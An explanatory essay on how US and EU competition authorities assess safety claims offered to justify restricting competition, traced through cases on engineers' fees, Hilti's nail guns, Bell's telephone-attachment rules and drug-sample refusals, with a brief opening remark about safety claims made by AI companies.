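# How competition authorities assess technical safety claims, and whether they could assess those made about AI

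## How safety claims reach competition authorities and who must prove them

Competition authorities are the public bodies that enforce competition law, which Americans call antitrust law. This law stops firms from fixing prices, shutting out rivals, or buying companies they would otherwise compete with. The United States has two federal authorities, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Justice Department. The European Commission enforces the European Union's rules together with national authorities, and Britain has the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA).

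Procedures vary by jurisdiction. The European Commission investigates, decides and fines, and the firm may then ask the EU courts to annul the decision. The US Justice Department has to sue and persuade a judge. The FTC can rule through an in-house procedure, subject to appeal, or go to court. American customers and rivals can also sue, and according to FindLaw's *Executive Summary Of The Antitrust Laws* they can claim three times their loss.

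A firm accused of limiting competition often answers that it acted for safety. It may say that a rival's telephone would damage the network, that a rival's nail would shatter, or that an unvetted app would steal users' data. A safety claim is a statement that conduct which limits competition is needed to prevent physical harm, security breaches or some other technical danger. These claims are hard to judge because lawyers and economists do most of an authority's work, while the disputes are about subjects such as metallurgy, pharmacology or software. People may get hurt if an authority rejects a true claim, but accepting a false one gives a monopolist an excuse it can use again. AI companies now make safety claims about which assistants can safely run on a phone, and about whether developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) may agree to slow down.

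### Three routes

Safety claims most often reach competition authorities when a powerful firm shuts out a rival and says the rival's product is dangerous. Section 2 of the US Sherman Act and Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union cover this conduct, though neither makes it unlawful to be large. Under Article 102, a dominant firm has what the EU courts call a special responsibility not to distort competition, so a refusal to supply that would be harmless from a small firm can be illegal from a dominant one.

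Competitors may also agree to limit what they do or how they do it, and defend the agreement as a protection for the public. Section 1 of the Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU treaty cover such agreements, and would cover one between AI developers to slow down.

Merging firms may also promise a safer product or better care. In 2012 St. Luke's, a hospital group in Idaho, bought a large doctors' practice in the town of Nampa. The FTC, the state and a rival hospital sued. The trial judge believed the purchase would improve patients' treatment but ordered St. Luke's to undo it, because doctors can work in teams and share electronic records without having the same owner. The appeals court upheld the order in 2015. In the EU such a promise counts as an "efficiency", a benefit of the merger that the firms must demonstrate. EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global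 realities* (2026) reports that new guidelines, for mergers notified after 1 January 2027, cover efficiencies in detail, including gains from innovation that take longer to appear. The 2004 guidelines they replace required firms to show that the benefit would reach customers, that it depended on the merger, and that the Commission could verify it.

(The EU's Digital Markets Act, which binds a few very large platforms in advance, has a separate integrity defence for measures that protect a platform's own system.)

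### Who must prove what, and how strongly

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans every contract in restraint of trade. Since almost any contract restrains somebody, the Supreme Court decided in 1911 that only unreasonable restraints count, and American judges have applied this "rule of reason" ever since. In its modern form, which the Supreme Court restated in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), it runs as a series of turns:

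1. The plaintiff must show that the restraint substantially harms competition in a particular market.
2. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendant must show that the restraint also has a benefit for competition.
3. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive alternative, meaning another way to the same goal with less harm to competition, would reasonably achieve that benefit.

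If the plaintiff fails at the last step, some courts then weigh the harm against the benefit. Each side must show that its version is more likely true than not. Judges condemn a few practices, such as naked price-fixing, "per se", meaning without this inquiry.

This sequence has no separate step for safety, so a defendant has to present safety as a benefit to competition, for instance by arguing that buyers want a secure phone and that strict control over apps gives them one to choose. This works when customers can see the safety and pay for it, but works badly when the danger falls on strangers, because a benefit to bystanders is not obviously a benefit to competition in any market.

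EU law lets firms raise safety claims more directly. A dominant firm may plead objective justification, a reason that makes otherwise unlawful conduct lawful. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) describes two forms, objective necessity and efficiency. For efficiency, the Commission looks for verifiable benefits, a fair share of them for consumers, conduct that is indispensable to achieving them, and some remaining effective competition. The guidelines also treat a product's security and privacy protection as part of its quality, so a security gain can count as a gain for consumers.

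In abuse of dominance cases, the burden of proof moves between the authority and the firm. The Court of First Instance (2007), the EU's lower court (now the General Court), set out the rules when Microsoft challenged a Commission decision. The Commission must prove the abuse. The dominant firm must raise any justification, with arguments and evidence, before the Commission's procedure ends. The Commission must then show that those arguments and that evidence cannot prevail, which requires a technical answer if the claim is technical.

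The point at which the firm must start defending itself is less settled. In its draft guidelines, the Commission proposed to presume that five kinds of conduct, including certain forms of tying, harm competition unless the dominant firm proves otherwise. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026) describes a retreat from that plan after heavy criticism. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission publishes landmark guidelines on exclusionary abuses by dominant companies* (2026) stresses that a presumption remains for some practices, including exclusive dealing.

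Article 101(3) of the EU treaty exempts an agreement between firms if it meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit. Every restriction must be indispensable to achieving these benefits. Finally, the agreement must not enable the firms to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. Firms that want the exemption must prove all four conditions, and since 2004 they have had to judge for themselves, without advance clearance, whether they qualify. In 1999 the Commission used the exemption to let Europe's washing-machine makers agree to stop selling their least energy-efficient models.

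The two systems therefore differ on who must prove whether a less restrictive alternative exists, which often decides safety cases. Under the American rule of reason, the plaintiff has to identify such an alternative. In Europe, the defendant has to show that its restriction was indispensable, both under Article 101(3) and when a dominant firm pleads efficiency. An authority with little technical knowledge is better off under the European rule, because the party that knows the technology has to explain why a milder restriction would not work.

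The EU courts require precise and consistent evidence of an infringement and give the firm the benefit of the doubt. For mergers, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set the standard of proof at "more likely than not" in 2023.

### The engineers who would not quote a price

The American starting point is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers. Its code of ethics forbade members to give clients any price information that would let them compare engineers before choosing one. Clients were supposed to choose by background and reputation, and if a client insisted on prices first, the engineer had to withdraw.

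The government sued in 1972. The society admitted the facts but defended itself on safety grounds. It argued that specifying an inefficient and needlessly expensive structure takes an engineer less money and effort than designing a good one, so engineers who compete on fees will do worse work and endanger the public. The argument had some merit, because fees came to about 5% of construction costs, while between 50% and 80% of the cost of a facility followed directly from the engineer's work on its systems and equipment. A client who saved on the fee could easily lose more on the building.

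The trial judge issued an injunction against the rule without making any finding on whether competition would have these effects. The Supreme Court took the case to decide whether he should have looked into this first, and held that he did not need to. Justice Stevens wrote for the Court that, under the rule of reason, courts consider whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, and cannot accept a defence that competition itself is harmful. He called the society's argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court made no exception for engineers, even though their projects often affect public safety. Anyone who wants an exception has to ask Congress, a point the Court repeated in 2021 when it ruled against the college sports association in *NCAA v. Alston*.

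So the Court never learned whether bidding makes bridges unsafe, and on its reasoning no engineering evidence could have helped the society. This approach spares judges a technical question they are ill equipped to answer, but it treats well-founded and invented fears alike.

The ruling is narrower than it first appears, though. The rule at issue was an absolute ban that applied equally to simple and complicated jobs, and to experienced and novice clients. The Court left the society free to propose a guideline aimed more closely at deceptively low bids and to ask the trial judge to adjust the injunction. It accepted that ethical norms may regulate and promote competition in a profession, and so pass the rule of reason. It also did not oblige anyone to compete on price. The society only lost the power to forbid price competition, as Quinn (1980) pointed out to fellow engineers in *The United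 States Supreme Court Decision*. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, agreed with the result but worried that the reasoning left too little "elbowroom" for professional services, as Vile (2009) recounts in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*.

Lawyers still disagree about whether the ruling against NSPE was a per se condemnation. *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025), the society's own retrospective, written by two lawyers, treats it as one. The Court, however, framed the case as a question about what may count under the rule of reason. That is the better reading, and it reaches further because it governs every defendant who gets the full rule-of-reason inquiry.

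One federal appeals court did allow a defence based on patient care. Chiropractors had sued the American Medical Association, whose ethics rules kept doctors from working with them. In *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983), the appeals court in Chicago held that the association could defend its boycott if it proved that its concern for patient care was genuine, objectively reasonable and the dominant motive for the boycott, and that nothing less restrictive would have addressed that concern. The association lost anyway. A trial judge found in 1987 that it had not shown that its view was reasonable throughout the boycott, or that a public information campaign would not have been enough. This defence is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's reasoning, and few defendants have had much success with it.

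### The nail gun

The founding case in Europe concerned nail guns, which use an exploding cartridge to drive a nail into concrete or steel. Hilti, a Liechtenstein company, sold about 55% of the nail guns in what was then the European Economic Community. Its newer guns took their cartridges from a plastic strip, which Hilti had patented. Other companies could make nails that fitted the guns, and two British ones, Eurofix and Bauco, did, but their customers still needed cartridges to fire them.

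Hilti used the strips to protect its nail sales from competitors. It supplied them to some customers only if they also bought a matching quantity of its nails, cut discounts for those who bought strips alone, pressed its Dutch distributor to stop supplying the British firms, and refused to honour guarantees on guns that had fired other makers' nails. Eurofix complained to the Commission in 1982 and Bauco in 1985. In December 1987 the Commission fined Hilti six million ECU, the unit of account that preceded the euro.

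Hilti admitted most of the conduct and said it had acted to protect users from inferior nails. In *Hilti AG v Commission of the European Communities* (1991), the Court of First Instance rejected this defence because Hilti had never asked the British authorities to rule that its rivals' nails were dangerous in its guns, although Britain had laws against dangerous products and misleading advertising, and officials to enforce them. Hilti's only explanation was that a complaint would have hurt its rivals Eurofix and Bauco more than its own conduct did. The judges rejected this explanation too. If the authorities had agreed with Hilti and banned the nails, the rivals would have lost nothing they had a right to, and if the authorities had disagreed, Hilti could hardly have gone on making the accusation. The Court held that, in those circumstances, it is not for a dominant firm to act on its own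 to eliminate products which it regards, "rightly or wrongly", as dangerous or inferior.

Hilti also argued that it could be liable to anyone injured by a bad nail, and supported this with legal opinions on English, German and French law. The Court answered that a company's own interpretation of national liability law could not take precedence over the competition rules. The Court of Justice dismissed Hilti's appeal in 1994.

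The Commission contended that a dominant supplier may never act on its own initiative to remove other products from the market, even if its concern about safety is sincere. The Court ruled more narrowly, relying on the circumstances that relevant laws existed, officials had powers to act, and Hilti had bypassed them. That reasoning is much weaker where no public body has the power or the knowledge to judge the danger. The case was also easier to decide because Hilti had conceded during the Commission's procedure, and confirmed in court, that its actions were not the least restrictive ones sufficient for its purpose. The Court did not have to consider a dominant firm that had gone to the regulator, failed to get an answer, and then acted.

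### How courts check technical findings

When a firm challenges a Commission decision, the EU courts review most of it in full but limit their review of complex economic and technical appraisals. In 2004, the Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominance by, among other things, withholding information that rivals needed to make their server software work properly with Windows. Microsoft challenged the decision, and the two sides disagreed on technical questions, including what "interoperability" meant. The Court of First Instance held that it could not substitute its own assessment of complex technical facts for the Commission's. Instead, it would check whether the Commission had followed the procedural rules, given reasons and stated the facts accurately, and whether it had made a "manifest error of assessment" or misused its powers.

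The Commission's margin of discretion has limits. The Court must still establish whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes all the relevant data, and can support the conclusions. The Court of Justice went further in 2011, ruling in several cartel cases that judges may not use this discretion as a reason to skip an in-depth review of law and fact. But checking evidence for gaps and contradictions is different from deciding who is right about the technology, so much depends on the quality of the technical work inside the authority.

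The judges in Microsoft's case took this restraint about technical matters from disputes over medicines and antibiotics in animal feed, where committees of scientists advise the institutions that decide. The Court did not discuss whether a competition authority, which has to borrow or hire most of its technical knowledge, has earned the same trust. The Commission complained that some of Microsoft's expert opinions relied on information that nobody else could see. The Court declined to exclude them, but said it would disregard any that lacked probative value without the underlying data. It also annulled the part of the Commission's decision that would have made Microsoft pay for an independent monitor with standing access to its premises, staff and source code. The Commission could take outside technical advice, but it could not hand over its own powers of investigation and make the firm pay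 for it.

American judges assess technical evidence earlier, when they decide whether an expert may testify. The test comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects. The Supreme Court told trial judges to consider whether the expert's theory can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, the technique's error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether the relevant scientists accept it. In 1999 the Court extended this duty to testimony from engineers and other technical experts. Since December 2023, Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, has stated expressly that the side offering the expert must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied.

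A Daubert ruling only excludes unreliable expert testimony. Two respectable experts can both pass and still contradict each other, and a judge with no technical training then has to choose between them. When the FTC has decided a case in its own administrative proceedings, courts of appeals come closer to the European position and accept its findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

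### Four questions, tried on the nails

Cases about telephones, medicines and phone software differ widely, but the same four questions are useful in each. Is the risk real? Does the conduct reduce it? Would something less harmful to competition work as well? Does the firm apply the same standard to itself? Courts ask the first three in some form whenever they test a justification. The fourth appears in no statute, but investigators ask it because a double standard shows up in letters and sales instructions, which lawyers know how to read.

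Hilti submitted a good deal of evidence to show that the risk was real. A corrosion laboratory in Manchester had compared its nails with those of Profix (as Eurofix was by then called) and Bauco. A materials-testing institute in Darmstadt reported on hydrogen embrittlement, in which hydrogen makes hard steel brittle. Staff described failed fastenings, and a market-research firm had asked plant-hire companies about their problems. Profix submitted a study that found its nails neither defective nor worse than Hilti's. The Commission answered that even the most favourable view of Hilti's evidence could not justify keeping the rival nails out of Hilti guns in all circumstances. The Darmstadt report and some of the Manchester laboratory's comments date from January 1989, more than a year after the Commission's decision, so it could not have weighed them. The Court of First Instance heard the case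 without a preparatory inquiry, in which it could have appointed its own expert, and nine years of proceedings ended without anyone establishing whether the rival nails were dangerous.

Even if the rival nails were unsafe, it is doubtful that Hilti's conduct reduced the risk. Tying cartridge strips to nails would have kept some rival nails out of Hilti guns, but it did not protect builders who already had them, and Hilti never warned its users. Some of the conduct had no visible link to safety. For example, when the British patent office had to set the fee for a compulsory licence to make the strips, Hilti asked for about six times the amount the office eventually set.

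Hilti had several milder options besides the complaint to the authorities that the Court relied on. It could have published a warning, though it said it held back for fear that Eurofix would sue. It could have put the safety requirement into a contract. According to a footnote in the European Commission's 1987 decision, the compulsory licences for the strips did this by obliging the licensee to take reasonable precautions to make the strips safe and suitable for Hilti tools. In September 1987 Hilti also promised the Commission that its guarantee would in future cover guns used with other makers' consumables "of matching quality". That condition excludes only poor nails, and nothing suggests that Hilti could not have adopted it years earlier.

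Hilti's weakest point was that it had not warned users of the danger it claimed. Its own expert on English liability law, a Cambridge professor, had written that if rivals' nails were as dangerous as Hilti said, a manufacturer in its position had a duty above all to warn users. According to the Commission, Hilti had never written to either rival about the safety of that rival's nails, and had told its salesmen not to criticise those nails in writing. It also withheld the information outsiders needed to judge whether a nail met its standard of compatibility, so only Hilti could say which nails passed.

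## Telephone equipment: the Bell System's claim that outside devices would harm the network

American engineers and officials spent more than twenty years examining a safety claim about telephone equipment, whereas nobody established whether the nails of Hilti's rivals were dangerous. The claim came from the Bell System, a group of companies under American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T). Its local companies served over 80% of American telephones, and its subsidiary Western Electric made the equipment. The group filed tariffs setting out its prices and conditions with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the sector regulator. These tariffs forbade customers to attach anything that the telephone company had not supplied, and customers who did so could lose their service. Bell argued that outside equipment could injure repair workers and degrade the network for other callers. The rule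 also prevented Western Electric's rivals from selling telephones or switchboards to Bell customers.

### A cup and a cradle

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone and kept people nearby from overhearing the call. Its makers sold more than 125,000 of them from 1921 on. In December 1948 they complained to the FCC that Bell was warning shops and customers against the device. The FCC dismissed the complaint seven years later. It found that the cup did no physical damage, and it rejected as "largely conjectural" Bell's one claim to the contrary, that such a clumsy attachment would lead to more telephones being left off the hook. But it concluded that the cup harmed telephone service, because a caller who sealed it against the face sounded fainter and less clear to the other party.

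The federal appeals court in Washington reversed the FCC in 1956. Bell had accepted that a caller could cup a hand around the mouthpiece. Judge David Bazelon (1956), in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America*, pointed out that a hand muffles speech at least as badly as the Hush-A-Phone, and that in both cases only the two people talking notice. He held that customers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". He did not decide the antitrust questions, but he remarked that it seemed unfair for Bell to sell equipment until the FCC stopped it, while a competitor had to wait for the FCC's permission.

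AT&T then rewrote its tariff to allow devices that endangered nobody and did not affect how the network worked, but it continued to forbid any direct electrical connection and any device that joined a telephone line to another communications channel. The new tariff therefore prohibited the Carterfone, which Thomas Carter, a Texan inventor, had sold since 1959. When an operator laid a telephone handset in its cradle, the Carterfone passed speech between the telephone line and a two-way radio, so that workers on an oil rig could talk to their families. AT&T did not sell such a product. It still threatened to suspend service on lines with a Carterfone, according to History of Computer Communications' *Carterfone, ATT and the FCC 1948-1967*.

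Carter sued under the antitrust laws. In 1966 the federal judge in Texas sent the technical dispute to the FCC, citing the agency's "special competence", and kept the antitrust issues to decide afterwards. The economic historian Peter Temin writes that the FCC had "eagerly" accepted Bell's arguments in the 1940s and 1950s. But Bernard Strassburg, who now ran the FCC bureau that supervised telephone companies, required AT&T to explain exactly how the Carterfone would damage the network.

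The FCC's hearing examiner found that the Carterfone had no material adverse effect on the telephone system, but he would have kept the general ban on outside devices because he feared that others could cause "serious harm to the heart of the nation's communications network". The commissioners' June 1968 decision, *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (Johnson, 1968), found that nobody had shown this fear to be substantial. AT&T had argued that it needed control of every part of the system because it was responsible for the whole, and that outside manufacturers would resist any improvement that made their products obsolete. Nicholas Johnson, writing for the commissioners, replied that the company could publish reasonable technical standards, revise them as the network changed, and still stop any device that caused actual harm. The FCC struck down the rule and declared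 it unlawful from the start. It did not matter whether Bell had known that the Carterfone was harmless, because Bell had barred the device without regard to its effect.

### The protective devices and the Academy's panel

AT&T's replacement tariffs began to take effect in January 1969. Customers could attach their own equipment, but only through a "protective connecting arrangement", a unit that Bell leased to them. Parts that controlled the network, such as the dial, still had to come from the telephone company. Several parties objected that the tariffs did not comply with the Carterfone ruling. The FCC answered that it could not settle the matter without more study.

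The agency was short of technical staff. History of Computer Communications relates that in early 1968 Strassburg's bureau hired the Stanford Research Institute to make sense of fifty-five companies' answers to an inquiry about computers and telephone lines. For the question of outside equipment, it turned to the National Academy of Sciences, which assembled a panel. Strassburg asked the panel whether dialling equipment had to come from the telephone company, whether Bell's protective devices were necessary, and what technical standards for connection would look like and who should administer them.

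Lewis Billig of the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit engineering organisation, chaired the panel and nominated its fourteen other members. One was a vice president of Bell Laboratories and another an assistant vice president of AT&T. The others included an executive of an independent telephone company and people from Xerox, the computer maker Univac, the Penn Central railway, the Stanford Research Institute and the federal government. Interested organisations supplied the panel's evidence in papers and briefings, some of them based on research the panel had requested. According to Billig, those papers made up most of the existing literature on the subject.

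The National Academy of Sciences panel explained the dangers in *Transmission and Protection Considerations*, a chapter of its report. The most serious was excess voltage. A badly made or installed device could put household current onto the telephone wires, and the protectors on the lines would usually not react to 110 volts. Repair workers handled the wires with bare hands because the wires were too fine and too close together for gloves, and a single cable could hold 2,700 pairs. A worker repairing one customer's line might therefore touch another customer's wire that was carrying household current.

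Long-distance systems carried many calls at once, and a signal that was too strong could add hiss or stray voices to other calls or, in the worst case, knock out the whole facility. The tariffs therefore limited the average signal arriving at the local exchange to 12 decibels below a milliwatt, about a sixteenth of a milliwatt. Computer users, unlike people who only talked on the telephone, had a reason to exceed the limit, because a stronger signal reduced errors in their own transmissions. The telephone companies' equipment had nothing in it to hold such signals back.

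Customers' equipment could also upset the signals that controlled the network. The caller's dial directed the call, so a faulty dial could misdirect it. Long-distance equipment used a 2,600-hertz tone as a control signal, so a device that put out too much energy near that frequency could disconnect a call or falsify the bill. A device that upset the electrical balance between a line's two wires also let conversations leak into neighbouring lines, and its owner might notice nothing wrong.

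*A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (National Academy of Sciences, June 1970) found that uncontrolled connection would be harmful and that the signal limits in Bell's tariffs had a sound technical basis. It also found that engineers of ordinary competence could understand and apply explicit written criteria for preventing the harm. The panel concluded that the harm could be prevented by Bell's protective devices, by a programme of technical standards with properly enforced certification of equipment, installation and maintenance, or by both together. It saw no technical reason why either remedy would hold back innovation much, and it left the choice to others because that choice depended on economics and industrial structure.

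Both Bell and its critics could read the panel's conclusions as a vindication. The panel confirmed the danger and endorsed Bell's remedy, but it also endorsed one that did not require Bell's involvement. In its main findings, the panel described what could go wrong but not how often it would.

### From exclusion to registration

In June 1972 the FCC opened a joint proceeding with the state utility regulators to choose a remedy. The states had reason to side with AT&T, because revenue from long-distance calls helped to keep local telephone rates low. Their association and seventeen state commissions studied 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' equipment and concluded in April 1973 that such equipment had worsened service. Five weeks later the FCC reported that the same data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own, according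 to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE* (CPE means equipment on the customer's premises). The FCC's method was better because it compared the two, and fault reports prove little without a comparison. But the tariffs required Bell's protective devices at the time, so the data could not show how unprotected equipment would affect the network.

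The Phonemate, an answering machine that ran on four batteries, was a better example for Bell's side. It had a design fault that could cause harm in some circumstances, although the FCC's staff had assumed in 1974 that four batteries were harmless. AT&T and the manufacturer settled the matter by building protective circuitry into every machine, which also showed that a manufacturer could provide the protection itself.

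In October 1975, nearly 27 years after Hush-A-Phone's complaint, the FCC adopted a registration programme, which became Part 68 of its rules. Customers could connect equipment directly if it met the published criteria, but unregistered equipment still needed a protective device. The procedures and specifications filled 112 pages. An appeals court upheld the programme in March 1977, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

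Part 68 turned the dangers the panel had described into limits that anyone could test equipment against. Under a 1997 edition of the FCC's *Hazardous voltage limitations*, no conceivable failure of registered equipment may put more than 70 volts on the telephone connection for more than a second, apart from the voltages used for control signals. When the FCC (1997) considered a request to align the rules with Canada's, the rules also covered signal power, line balance and billing. The Code of Federal Regulations (1999) provided for public notice and comment on applications, and let the FCC deny or revoke a registration.

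Nobody appears to have published a count of network faults before and after registration, so evidence of later harm is indirect. In 1977 the chairman of United Telecommunications, a large independent telephone group, proposed that every basic line include one telephone that the company owned and maintained, partly for safety. The FCC considered the proposal but declined to adopt it in August 1978. Two decades later the United States still relied on published limits. Even a complete absence of harm would not prove the original fears baseless, because every registered device had to meet standards designed to prevent that harm.

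### The antitrust suit

The Justice Department sued AT&T in November 1974 for monopolising telephone service and equipment (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The trial opened in 1981, and the government presented close to a hundred witnesses over four months. AT&T then asked the judge, Harold Greene, to dismiss the case, and he refused that September. He ruled before AT&T presented its defence, so his opinion is based on the government's evidence alone.

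AT&T argued that it had a legal duty to protect the network, and the government's own witnesses conceded that substandard equipment could do harm. Greene (1981), in *United States v. American Tel. & Tel. Co*, accepted that there were many suggestions of possible harm but held that the record did not show harms "sufficiently substantial" to justify the protective devices. Whoever controlled those devices decided which competitors could enter the market, when, and at what cost. AT&T would have to prove the danger when it presented its own case.

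The FCC had tested the safety claim through the Carterfone hearing and the Academy's panel. The Justice Department started from the Carterfone ruling and added engineering witnesses, competitors' testimony and, above all, AT&T's internal papers. AT&T relied on the Academy's report, but Greene noted that nobody had yet offered the report as evidence that its contents were true, or examined its reliability. The parties settled on 8 January 1982, before the trial had ended (Congressional Research Service, 1984). AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, and the suit ended without a final ruling on network harm.

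### Answers to the four questions

The panel found that the risk was real, and the Phonemate confirmed it, but the risk was probably small. Greene observed that equipment outside Bell's control, including foreign and agricultural equipment, had always been attached to the network, apparently without causing substantial harm. The government's evidence also indicated that AT&T had never found empirical support for its claim that the protective devices were needed to prevent actual harm.

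Bell's measures reduced the risk to some extent. The original ban kept out dangerous devices along with harmless ones. The panel thought that the protective devices could protect the network, but the government presented evidence at trial that they did not guard against every recognised harm, often duplicated other protection and made calls sound worse. Part of that evidence came from the engineer Vladislav Bevc, whose credibility as an expert suffered somewhat under cross-examination.

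Certifying outside devices was a less restrictive alternative, and AT&T had considered it in 1968. According to the government's evidence, technical standards that could have supported certification were available that year. AT&T's engineers had drawn up proposals by 1971. The company opposed the idea out of concern for its revenue and market position, and in 1972 it decided to keep withholding support to "buy time" while it prepared for competition. AT&T suggested at trial that certification would have brought delays. The FCC took seven years to get from the Carterfone ruling to registration, which gives that claim some support, though AT&T's opposition was one of the obstacles.

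Bell did not hold itself to the same standard. When its local companies installed equipment that Western Electric had bought from outside manufacturers, no protective device was necessary, but a customer who bought the identical model directly had to lease one. Bell had a possible answer, since its own technicians looked after the units they installed and the panel had named poor installation and maintenance as causes of harm. Bell's alleged conduct after the FCC adopted registration is harder to excuse. Having argued for years that registration would leave the network underprotected, Bell asked the FCC to relax technical standards that Bell itself had proposed. The government said Bell did this because the standards would now apply to its own equipment too. Greene could not treat this as a ground for liability, because American antitrust law generally protects what a company says when it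 petitions the government.

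## Drug samples: safety programmes as a reason not to supply generic makers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, found that some medicines could do grave harm and required strict controls on who could handle them. Several companies that made these medicines then cited the controls as a reason not to sell samples to manufacturers that wanted to make cheaper copies. The companies citing the controls were in a stronger position than Hilti, which never asked a regulator whether its rivals' nails were dangerous.

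### Why a copy needs the original

A company with a new medicine has to show the FDA that it is safe and effective, usually through long and expensive trials. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 lets the maker of a generic, a copy with the same active ingredient, rely on those trials. But the generic maker must show that the copy is bioequivalent, meaning the body absorbs it at a similar rate and to a similar extent. According to the FDA's *How To Obtain a Covered Product Authorization* (2022), this generally takes studies that compare the copy with the original, so the generic maker needs a supply of the original. It may need several production lots, to see how much the original varies, and more stock to keep in reserve. It can usually buy these from a wholesaler.

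Since 2007 the FDA has had statutory power to require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), a safety programme that goes beyond the label, when a drug's benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks. Under the strictest programmes, only specially trained or certified doctors may prescribe the drug, only certified pharmacies may dispense it, and patients may have to join a registry. Some of these drugs never reach ordinary wholesalers, so a generic maker has to ask the original manufacturer for samples, and that manufacturer stands to lose money by agreeing.

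Congress anticipated the problem in the 2007 law, which forbids a manufacturer to use a REMS to "block or delay approval" of a generic but does not require anyone to sell samples. According to the Association for Accessible Medicines (2014), the generic makers' trade body, the first House version of the law would have required sales at fair market value, and the Senate passed a similar rule in 2012, but neither provision was enacted.

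### Actelion v. Apotex

Actelion sold Tracleer, a treatment for high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Tracleer, which can damage the liver and cause birth defects, had a REMS. Generic makers, including Apotex and Roxane, asked for samples. Actelion refused "in purported compliance with the REMS program", in the words of *GEHA v Actelion* (2024), a ruling in a health insurer's later suit. In 2012 Actelion asked a federal court in New Jersey to declare that it had no duty to supply the generic makers, and they responded with antitrust claims.

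Actelion argued that the FDA required its restrictions, but also that it could refuse to sell even if the FDA required nothing. If the second argument was right, the court did not need to consider safety. The FTC opposed the second argument in *Federal Trade Commission’s Brief as Amicus Curiae* (2013), a submission from an outsider who advises the court without joining the case. The FTC was concerned about price, because the first generic typically sells for 20% to 30% less than the original, and the discount can reach 85% or more once several compete.

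American law generally leaves even a monopolist free to choose its customers, but the Supreme Court has recognised exceptions. In *Otter Tail* (1973) it ruled against a power company that carried electricity for others but refused to carry it for towns that wanted to replace the company as the local retailer. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985) it upheld liability for a ski company that ended a joint lift pass with a smaller neighbour and refused to sell the neighbour tickets even at full retail price. The Court was more cautious in *Trinko* (2004), rejecting a claim that the telephone company Verizon had served its rivals badly.

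The FTC argued that Actelion's refusal to supply samples fell within the exceptions even after *Trinko*. The generic makers said they would pay the full price, so Actelion was giving up profitable sales, which suggested that it expected to earn more by keeping them out of the market. They wanted a product that Actelion already sold to the public. The court also would not have to supervise a long relationship between rivals, since a single sale of a limited quantity would be enough. The FTC added that regulators had dealt promptly with the complaints about Verizon, whereas Actelion did not argue that the FDA had used its enforcement powers against refusals like this one.

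Judge Noel Hillman let the antitrust claims proceed in October 2013. Roxane had also alleged that Actelion refused to supply Zavesca, a drug with no REMS, and such a refusal would be hard to explain as compliance with a safety programme. The parties later settled, so that allegation was never tested.

### Mylan v. Celgene

Celgene had a much better safety argument. In the mid-twentieth century, doctors gave thalidomide to pregnant women for morning sickness, and countries banned it after it caused severe deformities in babies. In 1998 the FDA let Celgene sell it as Thalomid, to treat a complication of leprosy, on condition that Celgene ran a strict distribution programme called S.T.E.P.S. Revlimid, a chemical relative that became a major cancer drug, followed in 2005 with a similar programme. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Judge rules Mylan monopoly suit against Celgene can continue*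 (2015), only certified prescribers and pharmacies could handle Revlimid, and only patients enrolled in a strict contraception programme could receive it.

The generic maker Mylan started work on a copy of Thalomid in 2003. According to its complaint, as summarised by the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey (2014), Mylan could not buy samples from wholesalers because of S.T.E.P.S. It then asked Celgene directly, and says it showed Celgene the FDA's authorisation to release the drug outside the programme. Mylan had also sought Revlimid since 2009. It sued in 2014, alleging that Celgene was using the safety programmes as a pretext for refusing to supply it.

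When another generic maker, Lannett, sued Celgene in 2008, it attached a letter in which the FDA had told Celgene that it was "not the agency's intention" to let the restrictions keep generic makers from getting the drug for testing. The *Federal Trade Commission’s Brief as Amicus Curiae*, filed in Mylan's case in June 2014, cited this letter as an example of how the FDA tells a manufacturer that it may supply a particular generic maker without breaching its REMS.

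The FTC made no finding on safety, and it said when announcing the brief that it took no position on the facts (FTC, 2014). The commissioners had approved the brief by four votes to one. In a footnote, the FTC acknowledged that Celgene might still prove a legitimate business reason for refusing. The FTC had been investigating restrictions of this kind for several years but had not brought a case of its own.

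In December 2014 Judge Esther Salas refused to dismiss the main claims. According to the law firm Carlson Caspers, she reasoned that a firm normally has no duty to deal with a competitor but may have one if its refusal has no normal business purpose, as Mylan had alleged. The appeals court declined to review the question early.

After the two sides had exchanged evidence, Celgene asked for judgment without a trial. Law360's *Mylan Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Celgene Corporation* records that the judge at one point indicated she would rule partly for Celgene, because it could probably be liable for its conduct after Mylan's testing protocols were approved, but not before. That distinction is sensible, because a refusal may be ordinary caution until someone competent has checked the protocols, but afterwards it needs another explanation. Saiber (2018), one of the firms representing Mylan, reported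 that the judge found too many disputed facts to rule without a trial, including whether Celgene's conduct was anticompetitive.

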